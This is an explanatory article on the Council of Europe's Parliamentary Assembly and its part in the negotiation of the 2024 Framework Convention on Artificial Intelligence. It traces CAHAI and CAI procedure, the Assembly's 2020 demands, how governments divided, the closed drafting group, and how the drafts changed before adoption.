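# The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly and the making of the AI treaty, 2020–2024

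## What are the Parliamentary Assembly, CAHAI and the CAI, and who decides on a treaty?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that join it undertake to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's member governments adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Two committees of government representatives worked on the treaty. The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) studied from 2019 to 2021 whether a legal framework was feasible, and the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) negotiated the text. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, or simply the Assembly), a body of national parliamentarians, had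 called for a binding instrument from 2020 and gave its formal view on the draft in April 2024.

### The Council of Europe and its two organs

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949. It has 46 member states, down from 47 before Russia's membership ended on 16 March 2022. It is separate from the European Union, which has 27 members and can pass laws that apply directly inside them. The Council of Europe has no such power and works mainly through treaties. It has made more than 200, of which the European Convention on Human Rights is the best known. Polakiewicz, an official of the organisation's treaty office, wrote the standard account of the procedure, *Treaty-making in the Council of Europe* (1999). He stresses that these treaties owe their existence to the consent of the states that sign and ratify them. A state that does not ratify a treaty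 has no obligations under it, even if its government voted for the text.

The organisation's founding treaty, the Statute, gives it two main organs. The Committee of Ministers is the executive. Each member government has a seat, and the foreign ministers' permanent deputies in Strasbourg (the Ministers' Deputies) handle most of the business. Article 17 of the Statute allows the Committee to set up advisory and technical committees, and it created both CAHAI and the CAI under that article. The Assembly is the deliberative organ and cannot pass binding laws. According to the Council of Europe's official description, *Parliamentary Assembly*, delegations from the 46 national parliaments reflect the political balance at home and meet in four week-long sessions a year.

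The Assembly can adopt several types of text, and the type matters when tracing its influence. A resolution sets out the Assembly's own decision or position, often with proposals to national parliaments. A recommendation asks the Committee of Ministers for action that only governments can take. An opinion usually answers a question or responds to a text, such as a draft treaty, that the Committee of Ministers has submitted. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey by a network of parliamentary technology-assessment bodies, gives these definitions and states that recommendations and opinions need a two-thirds majority. Governments must reply jointly to a recommendation, as PACE's *The powers of the Assembly* explains, but they can refuse the request.

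### From mandate to ratification

The Committee of Ministers must approve a mandate for a treaty before drafting can start. The idea may come from the Assembly, the Committee itself, a conference of specialised ministers or one of several other bodies. The Assembly's formal means of proposing a treaty is Article 15.a of the Statute, under which the Committee considers possible treaties either on the Assembly's recommendation or on its own initiative.

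The Assembly has used that opening often. By its own count it inspired around 40 per cent of the organisation's conventions, and Polakiewicz credits it with originating more treaties than any other body. But "inspired" can cover both recommendations that prompted a treaty and those that came when governments were already moving towards one, and the percentage does not show which happened in any particular case.

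After approving an initiative, the Committee of Ministers assigns the drafting to a committee and sets that committee's task, membership and lifetime in its terms of reference. The drafters usually work under a standing "steering committee" for a policy field. An ad hoc committee reporting directly to the Committee of Ministers is the exception, but one drafted the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities of 1995. The Committee of Ministers may also start by asking a committee to study a problem and propose a suitable instrument, which is close to the task it gave CAHAI.

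The experts on these committees are mostly public officials who act on instructions from their governments. But Polakiewicz argued that they have more freedom than delegates at a diplomatic conference, because they also answer to the Committee of Ministers and do not directly commit their governments. The committees look for unanimity because few states would want to ratify a treaty produced by frequent majority decisions.

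The finished draft then goes to the Committee of Ministers, which sends it to the Assembly for an opinion. Under Article 23.a of the Statute, this consultation is optional. In a 1998 recommendation, the Assembly asked to be consulted on every draft, for a joint working group to deal with disagreements, and for recognition of co-decision, which would have meant that no treaty could be adopted without its agreement. The Committee of Ministers replied in April 1999 that it would consult the Assembly on all draft treaties except a small number of purely technical ones, but it did not concede co-decision.

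So the Assembly can firmly expect to be heard, but it has no veto. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* (2024) called the vote on the AI treaty indispensable to the procedure. The vote must take place, but governments need not follow the result. The same was true more recently of a draft protocol on involuntary psychiatric treatment. Mental Health Europe (2026), a non-governmental organisation, welcomed the Assembly's opposition to the protocol but noted that the opinion was non-binding and that the final decision lay with the Committee of Ministers.

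It is hard to say how much an opinion can change in practice, but Polakiewicz's account suggests that it is more likely to alter a draft's wording than to reopen a negotiated compromise. He wrote that opinions often contain valuable comments, which the Committee of Ministers takes into account when it finalises a text, but that discussions in the Committee are unlikely to produce major changes to a draft. There are exceptions, such as the monitoring system of the 1995 minorities convention, which governments settled only in the Committee of Ministers, after the drafting committee had sent up several options. But the drafters had left that question open, and the Assembly cannot count on them to do so with other treaties.

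The Assembly also had little time to influence the AI draft. The Committee of Ministers sent it the text on 20 March 2024, after the CAI had held ten plenary meetings over almost two years. The Assembly voted 29 days later, and the Committee adopted the treaty 29 days after that, on 17 May. The Council of Europe had already named that date when it announced that the draft had gone to the Assembly.

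Adopting a treaty requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the Committee of Ministers and a majority of all the representatives entitled to sit there. Opening a treaty for signature requires the same majorities. Before 1993 a single government could block the opening, and two draft conventions of the 1980s never reached signature. Signing marks a state's intention to join. Ratification, or an equivalent act such as acceptance or approval, normally makes the treaty binding on that state.

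The Assembly has no formal part in these last steps, but its members also sit in the national parliaments that will debate ratification. Polakiewicz saw consultation as useful partly because it lets governments gauge whether parliaments will accept a text. Ratification is voluntary and a known weak point. In *Defending the acquis of the Council of Europe*, a report to the Assembly, Kox (2017) complained that states too often delay ratification and so keep conventions from entering into force.

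### CAHAI and the CAI

CAHAI's mandate ran from 11 September 2019 to 31 December 2021. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), required it to examine "the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI, based on broad consultation and the organisation's existing standards. It had no instruction to write a treaty. It was due to deliver a progress report by 31 May 2020, and the budget allowed for two three-day plenary meetings in each of the following two years.

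Only member states could vote in CAHAI, and each had one vote. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021) lists 129 representatives in April 2021, including those of the 47 member states of the time, six observer states, 24 Council of Europe bodies, nine international organisations and 26 internet companies. In December 2021 CAHAI adopted its final paper, on the possible elements of a legal framework, and its mandate expired.

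The CAI took over on 1 January 2022 with a different job. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), its first terms of reference, instructed it to "establish an international negotiation process" and to deliver an "appropriate legal instrument" by 15 November 2023. The legal framework "can be composed of" a binding instrument covering all sectors, with further binding or non-binding instruments for particular ones. That wording permitted a treaty but did not quite require one. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), which cover 2024 and 2025, mention a framework convention, which the first terms do not, and move the deadline to 30 April 2024.

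Again each member state had one vote. There were more non-voting states than before, which mattered because the Committee of Ministers wanted countries outside Europe to be able to join the treaty. The explanatory report to the Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven observer states that took part in the negotiations. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission represented the European Union, and 68 civil society and industry representatives attended as observers.

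The CAI continued to work after the treaty was finished. Its second mandate also covered HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee met in plenary four more times between September 2024 and November 2025, according to its Council of Europe web page, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) has since succeeded it.

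### The Assembly's place in the two committees

The Assembly was a "participant" in both committees, a technical category distinct from the members (the governments) and the observers (mainly companies, civil society groups and some non-member states). CAHAI worked under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2011)24 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2011). The CAI worked under that resolution's replacement, *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), which took effect on the day the CAI's mandate began. The rules on the Assembly's position are the same in both resolutions.

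The terms of reference allowed the Assembly to send representatives, at its own expense, to meetings closed to the public. The CAI's page names the Assembly's secretariat among the bodies represented, so the Assembly's representative might be an official rather than a parliamentarian.

The Assembly could probably speak at the meetings, but this is an inference from the rules, as neither resolution has a clause on it. Both provide that participants "shall take part in the meetings", which suggests more than silent attendance, and rules from 1976 let even observers make statements with the chair's permission.

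The Assembly could also submit text. Article 7 of the rules of procedure, in both versions, allows a committee to put a participant's proposal to the vote if a member sponsors it, so an Assembly amendment needed the sponsorship of at least one government.

The Assembly could not vote, but this mattered less because ad hoc committees do not take substantive decisions by voting. They make unanimous recommendations or, failing that, make a majority recommendation and record the dissenting opinions. The more important limit was that the Assembly could not withhold agreement. A government that disliked a clause could prevent unanimity and have its dissent recorded, while the Assembly could only try to persuade. The CAI also came to do part of its work in a drafting group, with sessions open only to potential parties to the treaty, and the Assembly could never be a party.

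### What "framework" means

A treaty with "framework" in its title binds the states that ratify it just as any other treaty does. Council of Europe treaties go by many names (convention, agreement, charter, code, protocol), and Polakiewicz states that the name does not indicate any difference in legal nature or effects.

A framework convention sets general principles and obligations, gives each state considerable room in how to meet them, and leaves more detailed rules to later instruments. The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the text that went to the Assembly, recognises this "framework character" and adds that further instruments may supplement the convention on specific issues.

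Under Article 8 of that draft, for example, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to ensure adequate transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and the risk. "Shall" makes this an obligation, but "adopt or maintain" lets a state meet it with laws it already has. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, administrative measures and non-binding guidance can count too. Other articles are softer. Article 13, for instance, only calls on parties to enable controlled environments for testing AI systems, "as appropriate". A state that ratifies is legally bound, but how much it must change depends on the verb in each article and on its existing law.

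### Timeline, September 2019 to September 2024

- **11 September 2019:** CAHAI's mandate begins.
- **2020:** The Assembly adopts a series of resolutions and recommendations on AI.
- **December 2021:** CAHAI adopts its final paper; its mandate ends on 31 December.
- **1 January 2022:** The CAI's mandate begins.
- **4–6 April 2022:** The CAI holds its first plenary meeting, in Rome and online.
- **15 November 2023:** The CAI's original deadline for a legal instrument passes.
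- **11–14 March 2024:** The CAI holds its tenth plenary meeting, the last before the draft goes to the Assembly.
- **20 March 2024:** The Ministers' Deputies agree to transmit the draft to the Assembly.
- **18 April 2024:** The Assembly adopts Opinion 303 by 66 votes to 0, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*.
- **30 April 2024:** The draft is on the agenda of the Ministers' Deputies.
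- **17 May 2024:** The Committee of Ministers adopts the Framework Convention.
- **5 September 2024:** The treaty opens for signature in Vilnius. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union sign.

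## What did the Assembly ask for in 2020, and what did governments answer?

On 22 October 2020, the Assembly asked governments for a binding treaty on AI. The Committee of Ministers had created CAHAI thirteen months earlier to study a possible legal framework, so the Assembly was backing a process that governments had already opened. It added a clear preference for binding law and a list of what that law should contain. In 2021 the Committee of Ministers agreed to aim for treaty negotiations but committed to very little of the list.

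### The order of events

The request began with a motion of 9 April 2019, in which the Assembly's Committee on Political Affairs and Democracy called for national and international rules on AI (Bergamini, 2020, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence*). Such a motion starts work on a report and does not yet express the Assembly's position. In June the committee chose Deborah Bergamini, an Italian member, as rapporteur, the person who prepares the report and its accompanying draft texts.

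The Committee of Ministers created CAHAI on 11 September 2019, five months after the motion but a year before Bergamini finished her report. The motion may have encouraged governments. But Bergamini, who had good reason to claim any credit the Assembly deserved, did not present CAHAI as a response to it. She described governments that were already active. In February 2019 the Committee of Ministers had urged states to legislate against manipulation by algorithms. Later that month a conference in Helsinki, organised by the Council of Europe and the Committee's Finnish presidency, ended with a call for supervision and democratic oversight of AI. The Assembly's own interest also predated the motion, since work on *Justice by algorithm* (Cilevičs 2020), a report on policing and criminal justice, goes back to October 2018.

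People outside the Assembly were also discussing a treaty before it voted. Global Government Forum's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020) reported on a July 2020 CAHAI meeting attended by around 150 experts. The headline was premature, since CAHAI was still preparing its feasibility study, but it appeared three months before the Assembly made its request.

The Standing Committee, which acts for the Assembly between sessions, adopted the texts by videoconference. It passed the main resolution unanimously, according to the Assembly's news item *Establishing a ‘legally binding instrument’ for democratic governance of AI*.

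### Why Bergamini thought self-regulation was not enough

By 2020 many technology companies had published ethical principles for AI. Bergamini thought these gave developers and critics a shared language, raised awareness of risks, and set goals against which people could later judge a company's conduct. But she objected that companies had written the rules for themselves, and that the rules gave nobody a solid basis for holding companies responsible. Google, for example, announced seven AI principles in 2018 and launched an outside ethics board in 2019, then closed it less than two weeks later after a controversy over its members.

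Examples like this show that voluntary rules can be weak, but they provide little evidence that a treaty would do better. Bergamini's case for law depends more on incentives. She argued that companies put their shareholders first while their systems increasingly influence politics. She quoted internal Facebook research that found that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools. Governments may also tolerate some bad conduct to get a technology they consider vital.

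So she wanted an independent body to supervise compliance and act before harm occurred. She thought fines after the fact would not be enough, because large companies can usually afford them and the damage often cannot be undone once a system is in use. She gave no figures for the claim about fines. She also did not specify whether the body would be national or international, or what powers it would have over a company, and the Assembly did not settle these points when it took up the idea.

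### What the Assembly asked for

The Standing Committee adopted Bergamini's drafts with only small changes in wording. In Resolution 2341, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), it called on the states taking part in CAHAI to work towards a legally binding instrument, with additional instruments for particular sectors where necessary. The main instrument was to secure five ethical principles:

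- transparency, including the ability to explain how a system works
- justice and fairness, including non-discrimination
- human responsibility for decisions, with legal liability and remedies
- safety and security
- privacy and data protection.

Few governments would have objected to these. Bergamini cited research that found extensive agreement on them across many sets of AI guidelines. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted a similar list in May 2019.

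The Assembly's other demands were more contentious because they concerned power. It wanted the instrument to limit how states and private actors could use AI to control people, and gave automated censorship and mass surveillance through smartphones as examples. It wanted safeguards against the concentration of data and influence in a few major companies, and democratic oversight of those companies. It also asked for measures against election interference and the spread of misinformation. To guarantee compliance, it called for Bergamini's "independent and proactive oversight mechanism".

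The Assembly put its request to governments in a companion text, Recommendation 2181, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020). It asked the Committee of Ministers to take the resolution into account and to support the preparation of a legally binding instrument, "possibly in the form of a convention". The Assembly wanted the instrument to cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, address all stakeholders and include mechanisms to implement it.

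The recommendation set no date for negotiations. Its most ambitious phrase was probably "addressed to all stakeholders", because a treaty binds states and can apply to companies only indirectly, by requiring states to regulate them.

The Standing Committee adopted texts from six other reports on the same day. Resolution 2342, *Justice by algorithm* (2020), which dealt with policing and criminal justice, called for a register of all AI applications in the public sector, regular human rights impact assessments and effective judicial review. The Assembly warned in the accompanying Recommendation 2182, also titled *Justice by algorithm* (2020), that different national standards could lead to "ethics shopping", with developers moving to places with less demanding standards. Resolution 2343, *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2020), urged states to give equality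 bodies the powers and resources to deal with AI cases, and national parliaments to require the government to give notice before a public authority deployed such technology.

The report on work led the Assembly to request a European legal instrument that would also strengthen work-related social rights, according to a Council of Europe summary of the debates. The three remaining reports dealt with health care, brain-computer interfaces and autonomous vehicles.

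The Assembly pressed for a treaty more strongly in some of these texts than in others. The policing recommendation only asked ministers to consider the risks "when assessing the necessity and feasibility" of a legal framework, which left open whether one was needed, although the Assembly called for a binding instrument in another text the same day.

### How governments divided in December 2020

CAHAI met online from 15 to 17 December 2020 to finish its feasibility study. The secretariat's minutes, the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), record the positions of individual governments.

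Rik Daems, the Assembly's President, said at the opening of the meeting that self-regulation was not enough, and mentioned the risks of facial recognition, threats to free elections and the manipulation of consumers. He asked for a legal instrument with both binding and non-binding elements, which left some room for governments that preferred guidance to law. Christian Kastrop, a German state secretary speaking for the presidency of the Committee of Ministers, called for urgent regulatory action, and Casper Klynge of Microsoft supported a legal framework.

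The argument that followed was about how firmly CAHAI should recommend a treaty. The Netherlands, Sweden, Israel and Russia wanted a neutral conclusion that would not promote one type of instrument over another. The Netherlands gave the fullest reasons:

- The draft had not shown clearly enough where existing law fell short.
- A law is not effective merely because it is binding, so non-binding instruments might sometimes work better.
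- Governments should first learn which rules they needed and whether those rules should apply to one sector or to all.
- New rules might overlap with or contradict existing ones, become outdated, or create unnecessary administrative work.

Sweden shared the concern about overlap and asked for a closer look at which existing instruments applied to AI. Canada, an observer, wanted a deeper analysis of the risks and of how current law addressed them. Japan, another observer, urged careful consideration before any step towards a binding instrument. It said AI was hard to regulate because it was hard to define, and preferred to work out specific measures through use cases and field trials.

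Germany, by contrast, argued that rules are effective only if people can be certain what the law requires, and that this called for a new instrument specifically on AI. Belgium said that CAHAI should give ministers clear guidance and could not ignore the need for more than soft law (non-binding instruments such as guidelines). Hungary and Poland also supported a binding instrument. CAHAI's chair, Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, worried that if the committee offered too many options, it might end up with no result.

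Russia asked for a neutral conclusion but also favoured a comprehensive binding document such as a convention, so a request for neutrality did not always mean opposition to a treaty. Russia objected mainly to particular ideas in the draft, such as a single European body to certify AI systems, which it thought would intrude on the powers of member states.

The minutes also contain the most direct evidence that the Assembly's October texts had some effect. Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Russia "underlined" that CAHAI had to take into account the opinions of the Assembly and of industry, both of which wanted a binding instrument. So the Assembly had given supporters of a treaty an argument to use against doubters. But the five governments also cited industry, and the minutes do not record any government changing its mind because of the Assembly.

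Everyone eventually accepted a compromise under which CAHAI would work on the elements of an appropriate legal framework, which "could include a binding legal instrument", together with non-binding instruments as appropriate. The committee then adopted the study unanimously.

### What the feasibility study concluded

In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI found gaps in the law on AI, but no legal vacuum. Existing human rights law applies to AI, but in general terms that courts may find hard to interpret. No instrument expressly guaranteed human oversight, technical robustness or transparency for AI systems in general. The Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, Convention 108+, covers only personal data. Its protection against automated decisions applies only if a system made the decision alone, so a hurried check by an official with too little information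 could be enough to remove it. People could go to court over a breach of their own rights, but had much less recourse against harm to elections or democratic institutions.

CAHAI compared several ways to fill these gaps. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would make a strong statement, but it would be poorly suited to detailed requirements and would add to the work of an overloaded court. Amending Convention 108+ or the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime would let governments use existing supervisory networks, but each treaty covers only part of the problem.

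The remaining option was a new treaty, which could be either a detailed convention or a framework convention. A detailed convention could give individuals rights they could invoke directly, but states might refuse to join if it was too rigid. A framework convention would be easier for states to accept, but people would usually need further national legislation before they could rely on it.

CAHAI quoted the Assembly's recommendation when it discussed the first of these two options. It also agreed with Bergamini that voluntary rules lack effective enforcement and accountability and are not enough on their own. But CAHAI drew on several expert reports that had reached similar conclusions, and it cited her report only in a footnote, after an assessment by the European Commission, so she should not be credited with the idea.

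CAHAI reasoned that the interests of companies do not always match those of individuals or society, so a legal structure obliging companies to respect specific rights "may be appropriate", especially where those interests diverge. The final recommendation was that a suitable framework would "likely" combine binding and non-binding instruments, and that any binding instrument should not be too prescriptive.

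*Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a guide for the general public, summarised the study as finding that a new legal framework was needed. David Leslie sat on CAHAI's bureau, so he knew the discussions well, but the committee had agreed on something weaker than a clear call for a treaty.

### The Hamburg decision and the reply to the Assembly

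At the December meeting, France wanted the study to reach the Committee of Ministers quickly so that CAHAI could get more political guidance. The Committee gave that guidance on 21 May 2021, in a decision at its annual ministerial session in Hamburg. On 7 July, the Ministers' Deputies replied to Recommendation 2181 in *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe Committee of Ministers, 2021). Their response to the request for a binding instrument is almost entirely a quotation from the Hamburg decision.

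At Hamburg, the ministers gave priority to work on an appropriate legal framework for AI and told their deputies to focus on one that could include a binding instrument covering all sectors. The CAI's first terms of reference later repeated this wording. The ministers also wanted negotiations on the instrument to start by May 2022. This gave the Assembly much of what it had asked for in the first half of its request, and went further by setting a target date, which the recommendation had not done.

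But the Committee of Ministers did not promise a convention. It called the framework only "possible", and the deputies were to look at "the full range of possible options". The Committee accepted that the framework should cover the development, design and application of AI, which is close to the Assembly's "whole life cycle". It added that the framework should be "conducive to innovation", a condition the Assembly had not set.

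In their reply, the deputies mentioned business operators as users of AI but did not say whether the instrument would place obligations on them. They did not respond to the Assembly's requests for democratic oversight of large companies, limits on the control of people or an independent oversight mechanism. They did not reject these ideas either, so the questions remained for CAHAI and the later negotiators.

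The ministers also did not credit the Assembly with the decision. The deputies wrote that they had "carefully examined" the recommendation, then drew the Assembly's attention to a decision that ministers had taken almost seven weeks earlier. The quoted passage mentions CAHAI's feasibility study but not the recommendation. The omission is only weak evidence that the Assembly had no influence, because governments do not always list what persuaded them, and the study before the ministers quoted the Assembly's request. But the reply does not support the claim that the request caused the decision.

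The Assembly received a similar answer to its recommendation on discrimination. Two committees of government experts had already commented. The anti-discrimination committee welcomed the recommendation in the Council of Europe's *Observations of the Steering Committee on Anti-Discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion* (2021), and the human rights committee noted the accompanying resolution "with interest" in the Council of Europe's *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2183(2020)* (2021). In September the deputies repeated the Hamburg decision and promised to "bear in mind" the Assembly's concerns in future work, in the Council of Europe Committee of Ministers' *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2021).

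### CAHAI's final paper

At a meeting that ended on 2 December 2021, CAHAI adopted its last paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). It recommended that the framework "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument", meaning one that applies across sectors. A year earlier, the committee had agreed only that a framework could include such an instrument. The most likely reason for the change is that ministers meeting in Hamburg had by then indicated which option they wanted their deputies to focus on.

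CAHAI went as far on private actors as the Assembly could reasonably have hoped. It recommended that the instrument apply to the development, design and use of AI systems by public or private actors, and repeated this in its recommendations on purpose, scope and fundamental principles. Negotiators later reopened the question.

CAHAI excluded national defence from the treaty because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes it from the organisation's work. It left open whether the treaty could cover national security and "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military purposes. *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI* reported that Francesca Fanucci, a civil society critic, found it "particularly worrisome" that member states could decide whether to include dual-use AI. Resolution 2341 had not mentioned a security exemption, but such an exemption could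 cover some of the state surveillance that the Assembly wanted the instrument to limit.

The Assembly had asked for human responsibility and remedies in general terms, but CAHAI was more specific about human review. It recommended a mandatory right to have a person review decisions that public authorities made with the help of AI, unless other legitimate grounds overrode it. It also recommended that people receive meaningful information about the system's role. For decisions affecting legal rights or other significant interests, in the public or private sector, CAHAI proposed a right to know that AI was involved and a right to choose contact with a human, subject to exceptions in law.

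The committee also recommended protecting whistleblowers who reveal AI systems that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law, within legitimate legal limits on disclosure. CAHAI proposed that the treaty allow bans or moratoriums on AI systems whose risks were unacceptable and could not be reduced by other means. Resolution 2341 had demanded neither measure. For bans and moratoriums, CAHAI suggested particular attention to biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance and to social scoring that determines access to essential services.

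The Assembly got less on oversight and corporate power. CAHAI advised negotiators to consider including independent national supervisory authorities, and it recommended a committee of the parties to support the treaty's implementation. Neither was quite the mechanism the Assembly had wanted to guarantee compliance. CAHAI recognised that the concentration of economic power and data in private hands could undermine democratic processes, and wrote that the role of companies such as online platforms should "be considered". It proposed no specific safeguard and suggested leaving political micro-targeting and deepfakes to separate sector-specific instruments.

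## How did the negotiations arrive at a framework convention, and what part did the Assembly play?

According to the negotiators, the treaty became a framework convention because governments wanted countries outside Europe to join and could agree with them only on general principles. Between June 2022 and March 2024, the negotiators removed most of the text's specific individual rights and its equal treatment of public bodies and companies. The Assembly argued for broad coverage in the CAI's plenary meetings, but governments made the final compromises in a drafting group that the Assembly could not attend.

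### How "framework" entered the title

On 30 June 2022, the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to move quickly on a legally binding instrument and gave it two possible names, "convention" and "framework convention". According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)414* (2022), ministers also wanted a text that focused on general common principles and was open to non-member states. This settled that there would be a treaty, which the CAI's terms of reference had not quite done, but left open how detailed it would be.

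The first draft, known as the zero draft, bears the same date. For months afterwards, official papers referred to a "[framework] Convention", the brackets marking the word as undecided. The Council of Europe's *4th Bureau Meeting* (2023), dated 2 March, still had the brackets. In May, the organisation's heads of state and government met in Reykjavik and called the text the "Framework Convention" in their declaration.

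It is not clear which governments pressed for the word. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the public documents from the plenary meetings do not show individual states' positions. When she asked the CAI's secretariat for the preparatory papers, it told her they were not public.

The reasons for choosing a framework convention are better known. One was that it would be easier to join. CAHAI's feasibility study had also warned that detailed obligations could be premature and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation. According to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the EU also wanted a "flexible framework convention" consistent with its own AI Act, so countries outside Europe were not alone in preferring this form.

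EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) records a June 2024 conference at which negotiators explained the result. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the CAI, said negotiators had fought hard over whether to build on European law or aim for global reach. He favoured global reach because most AI systems come from outside the EU, and often from outside Europe. David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, said his job had been to keep the treaty usable for as many states as possible, and that he had little interest in signing one based on European law.

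Mario Hernández Ramos, the head of Spain's delegation, said that some governments wanted detailed national laws before they accepted binding international ones, and that general principles were the only way to keep them involved. All three men were defending a treaty they had helped to write, but Hernández Ramos's account is the most persuasive because he was describing a concession by Spain, which had wanted a specific list of rights for the age of AI and did not get it.

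### Why the drafting group was closed

The CAI created the drafting group at its second plenary meeting, on 21–23 September 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), some delegations wanted a smaller format and preferred to publish a description of the draft only after agreeing on its main elements. The committee told the group to report to the plenary and limited it to potential parties to the treaty. This limit let in the United States and Canada, which had no vote in the CAI, and kept out the Assembly, companies and civil society groups.

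The official report gives no reason for the limit. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a Euractiv report that the United States had asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that the committee never formally took the decision, and that the secretariat recorded it under American pressure. The official report, however, does record a decision. Whichever account of September is correct, governments could have reversed the limit in January 2023 and did not.

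The January challenge came from six observers, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations (CINGO). They asked to join the group or at least to watch it without speaking. Four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023). Schneider replied that consulting outside groups did not require opening every discussion to them, and that CAHAI had already involved them extensively. He proposed the following working method:

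- A plenary meeting would come before and after each drafting session.
- Everyone in the plenary would receive the new text, with reasons for the changes, within a few days of the session.
- They could then comment and propose wording until the next plenary.

The committee accepted this and kept the group closed. In February, after leaks about delegations' positions, Schneider added that negotiators needed to be able to take a position without being quoted publicly.

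Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) contrasted the closed sessions with the 2020 call for democratic governance of AI, and argued that the sessions conflicted with the CAI's terms of reference. But confidential drafting is normal in the Council of Europe. As Stoyanova recounts, the Assembly asked in 1965 for treaties' preparatory papers to be published. The Committee of Ministers refused but agreed to publish explanatory reports that do not reveal who argued for what.

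The organisers later tried to give those outside the drafting group more opportunity to comment. In October 2023 they met the delegations that were not in the group, and they scheduled the group's December session before the plenary so that others could respond to the new text, according to the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023). This approach required enough time between a compromise and its approval, and in March 2024 there was very little.

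### What changed between the drafts

The zero draft followed most of CAHAI's recommendations. The revised version of January 2023 was largely similar, and Stoyanova dates the first substantive changes to the working draft of July 2023. That draft dropped the defined terms "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject" (a person affected by a system), along with most of the rights that earlier versions had given AI subjects.

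Schneider prepared the July text with the secretariat, and asterisks marked the many provisions that the committee had not yet discussed, so the text is weak evidence of what governments had agreed. The December draft, which the Council of Europe (2023) published after the committee's second reading, is better evidence, and its brackets and options show where governments still disagreed.

| | Zero draft, June 2022 | Working draft, July 2023 | Draft of December 2023 | Text of March 2024 |
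|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private actors | Same scope as public bodies | No distinction between public and private | Three options | Each party declares its approach |
| Human review of decisions | A right | General procedural guarantees | Importance recognised, but no separate right | Only in the explanatory report |
| Knowing that one is dealing with AI | A right | A right, with the option of a human where appropriate | A duty on states to ensure, or seek to ensure, notice | A duty to seek to ensure notice |
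| Bans | Some potentially prohibited practices defined, plus a power to ban others | A duty to set up mechanisms for bans or other measures | The same duty, in brackets | A duty to assess the need for a ban or other measures |
| National security | Only defence outside the scope | A possible ground for restrictions | Four options | Outside the scope |

Some provisions were added and removed between drafts instead of weakening steadily. The revised draft of January 2023 had an article on health and the environment, but the July draft did not. Delegations asked for its return in October, and it reappeared in December with the environment in brackets. By March 2024 it had been removed again, leaving references in the preamble and in the article on public consultation. A bracketed article on protection for whistleblowers also appeared in December, but was later reduced to a mention in the explanatory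 report. Public registers of high-risk systems, similar to the register the Assembly had wanted for the public sector, were also proposed in October, but the December article on transparency did not include them.

Smaller changes in wording also mattered. In January 2024 the committee was still debating whether states should "ensure" certain results or only "seek to ensure" them, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024). The March text required states to ensure that AI activities were compatible with human rights, but only to seek to ensure that AI did not undermine democratic institutions.

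Stoyanova concludes that the negotiations lowered the concrete level of protection, but she does not think a general text is always weaker. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the treaty does not sort AI systems into risk categories. She argues that this is because the treaty is written at a more abstract level, and that its obligations are not necessarily less robust as a result.

### Ævarsdóttir's part in the CAI

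The Assembly sent an Icelandic parliamentarian, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, to the negotiations. She chaired the Assembly's Sub-Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in 2022–2023 and addressed the CAI in January 2023. In her report to the Assembly on the finished draft, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024), she wrote that she had attended several plenaries, submitted written comments and drafting proposals, and could present them orally where necessary.

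She could not attend the drafting group. She complained that it had settled some of the final compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, at the very last stages, and that the plenary then received them "with no time for meaningful analysis and debate". She considered this a departure from earlier Council of Europe practice and thought the time pressure had probably not improved the text.

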